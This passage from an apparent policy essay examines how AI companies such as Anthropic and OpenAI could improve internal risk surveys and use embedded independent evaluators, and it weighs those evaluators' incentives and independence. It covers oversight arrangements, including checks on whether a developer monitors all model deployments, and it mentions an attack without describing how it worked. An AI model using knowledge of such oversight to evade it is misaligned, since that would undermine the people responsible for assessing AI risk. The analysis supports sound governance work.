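METR's recommendations for Anthropic's staff surveys are the most specific proposals for improving forecasts inside an AI company. METR recommended either adding an answer option for chances below 1% or letting participants enter their own percentages. It also recommended more neutral wording, a larger sample, and a description of what access participants had had to the model and for how long.

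Letting advisers give any percentage would help more than adding another option, which would still leave one answer covering everything from 1% to 50%. It would also reduce the gain from shading an estimate near the 50% line. If one of 16 people moves from 55% to 45%, the share answering "likely" in the old format falls by 6 percentage points, while the average of freely chosen percentages falls by only 0.6 points. Anthropic could also score the answers later if it defined the event clearly enough. "Modest" improvements to a model's tools, for example, could mean a week of work by one engineer or three months by a team.

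Neutral wording mainly addresses conformity. An employee who knows which answer will delay a release can still give that answer even when the question is neutral. A larger sample makes the result more precise and reduces each person's influence, but it won't remove a bias that most of the staff share. METR's suggestion that Anthropic report other evidence may therefore matter more. Anthropic could track how quickly its algorithms become more efficient, or how much it spends on the various inputs to AI research. Employees would find it harder to slant a spending record than an opinion, although someone still has to interpret the record.

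These changes would cost little compared with training a model. It isn't publicly known whether Anthropic has run a survey that includes all of them. Its survey about Mythos Preview was only slightly larger than the one METR criticized.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. Evaluators with this access can compare a risk report with the evidence and discussions behind it, which makes misreports easier to detect. Chan's audit scheme depends on such detection.

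Outside testers' access during development matters because a test of the finished model can miss problems that arose earlier. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version, shortly before release. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face arose much earlier in development, and such testing couldn't have caught it.

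Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic pays for the work directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since an agreement in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

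On October 15 Anthropic said that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio as an evaluator and says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Accenture's business with Anthropic raises doubts about whether Accenture meets that standard, although a company of its size may not depend on any one client.

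In comments collected by Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued that METR's team of six is too small to audit a leading AI company. Large banks, he pointed out, have whole teams of resident examiners. Six people would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and would know far less than the company's staff about where to look. An insider could then mislead them by leaving something out, without stating a false number.

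OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16. thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. OpenAI presented the arrangement as fulfilling the White House accord, a voluntary agreement from September, and didn't mention Altman's earlier promise.

Evaluators also need employees to speak to them. Before signing these agreements, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC report republished by Formosa Deportiva as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If he is right, evaluators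 could fail to learn what staff privately believe even with access to every document.

### Do outside evaluators have the same incentive?

An embedded evaluator who can't block a release is also an adviser. Many people choose this work because they worry about AI, so she may care a great deal about the decision, but she can influence it only through her findings. She could overstate a risk to get a release delayed, just as a hawk without a vote could overstate inflation. Rules against owning shares remove a reason to understate risk, but they don't stop an evaluator who sincerely wants a delay from overstating it.

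An evaluator may also lean in the company's favor. If she needs its money or its permission to return, she has a reason to avoid upsetting it, and the forensic experts favored the side they thought had hired them. Even if her funding is independent, she may want to keep her access because her organization's reputation depends on it.

METR's record so far gives some evidence against both suspicions. It criticized Anthropic's survey but agreed that the risk was very low. An evaluator determined to cause alarm could have left that out. METR's terms have also improved. Anthropic could have vetoed that review, whereas the companies that took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) had no right to approve the industry-wide report. But METR cautions that the pilot behind that report wasn't designed to hold companies robustly to account.

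An evaluator's gain from exaggerating also depends on how much the company heeds her findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations may achieve little if findings carry little weight in decisions. Publication gives the evaluator a second audience that might pressure the company when its executives ignore her. It also lets other experts check her reasoning, so exaggerating publicly puts more of her reputation at risk than exaggerating privately.

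Apollo Research proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims made by the developer. This leaves less room for bias than a general judgment of whether a model is safe. For example, an evaluator might check whether the developer monitors every place where it runs the model. That question has a yes-or-no answer, and a second evaluator should reach the same one. But the developer chooses the claims, so someone should also look for risks that those claims don't cover.

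A company can still choose its own evaluators and end a voluntary arrangement. An audit law such as Illinois's SB 315 could make outside review harder to abandon, but an auditor whom the company selects and pays would still have a reason to please it. A regulator could weaken that reason by assigning auditors at random from an approved list and paying them from a fund that all the companies pay into. Even then, auditors could have strong views about whether AI should slow down, so the regulator would need to keep and score their forecasts too.
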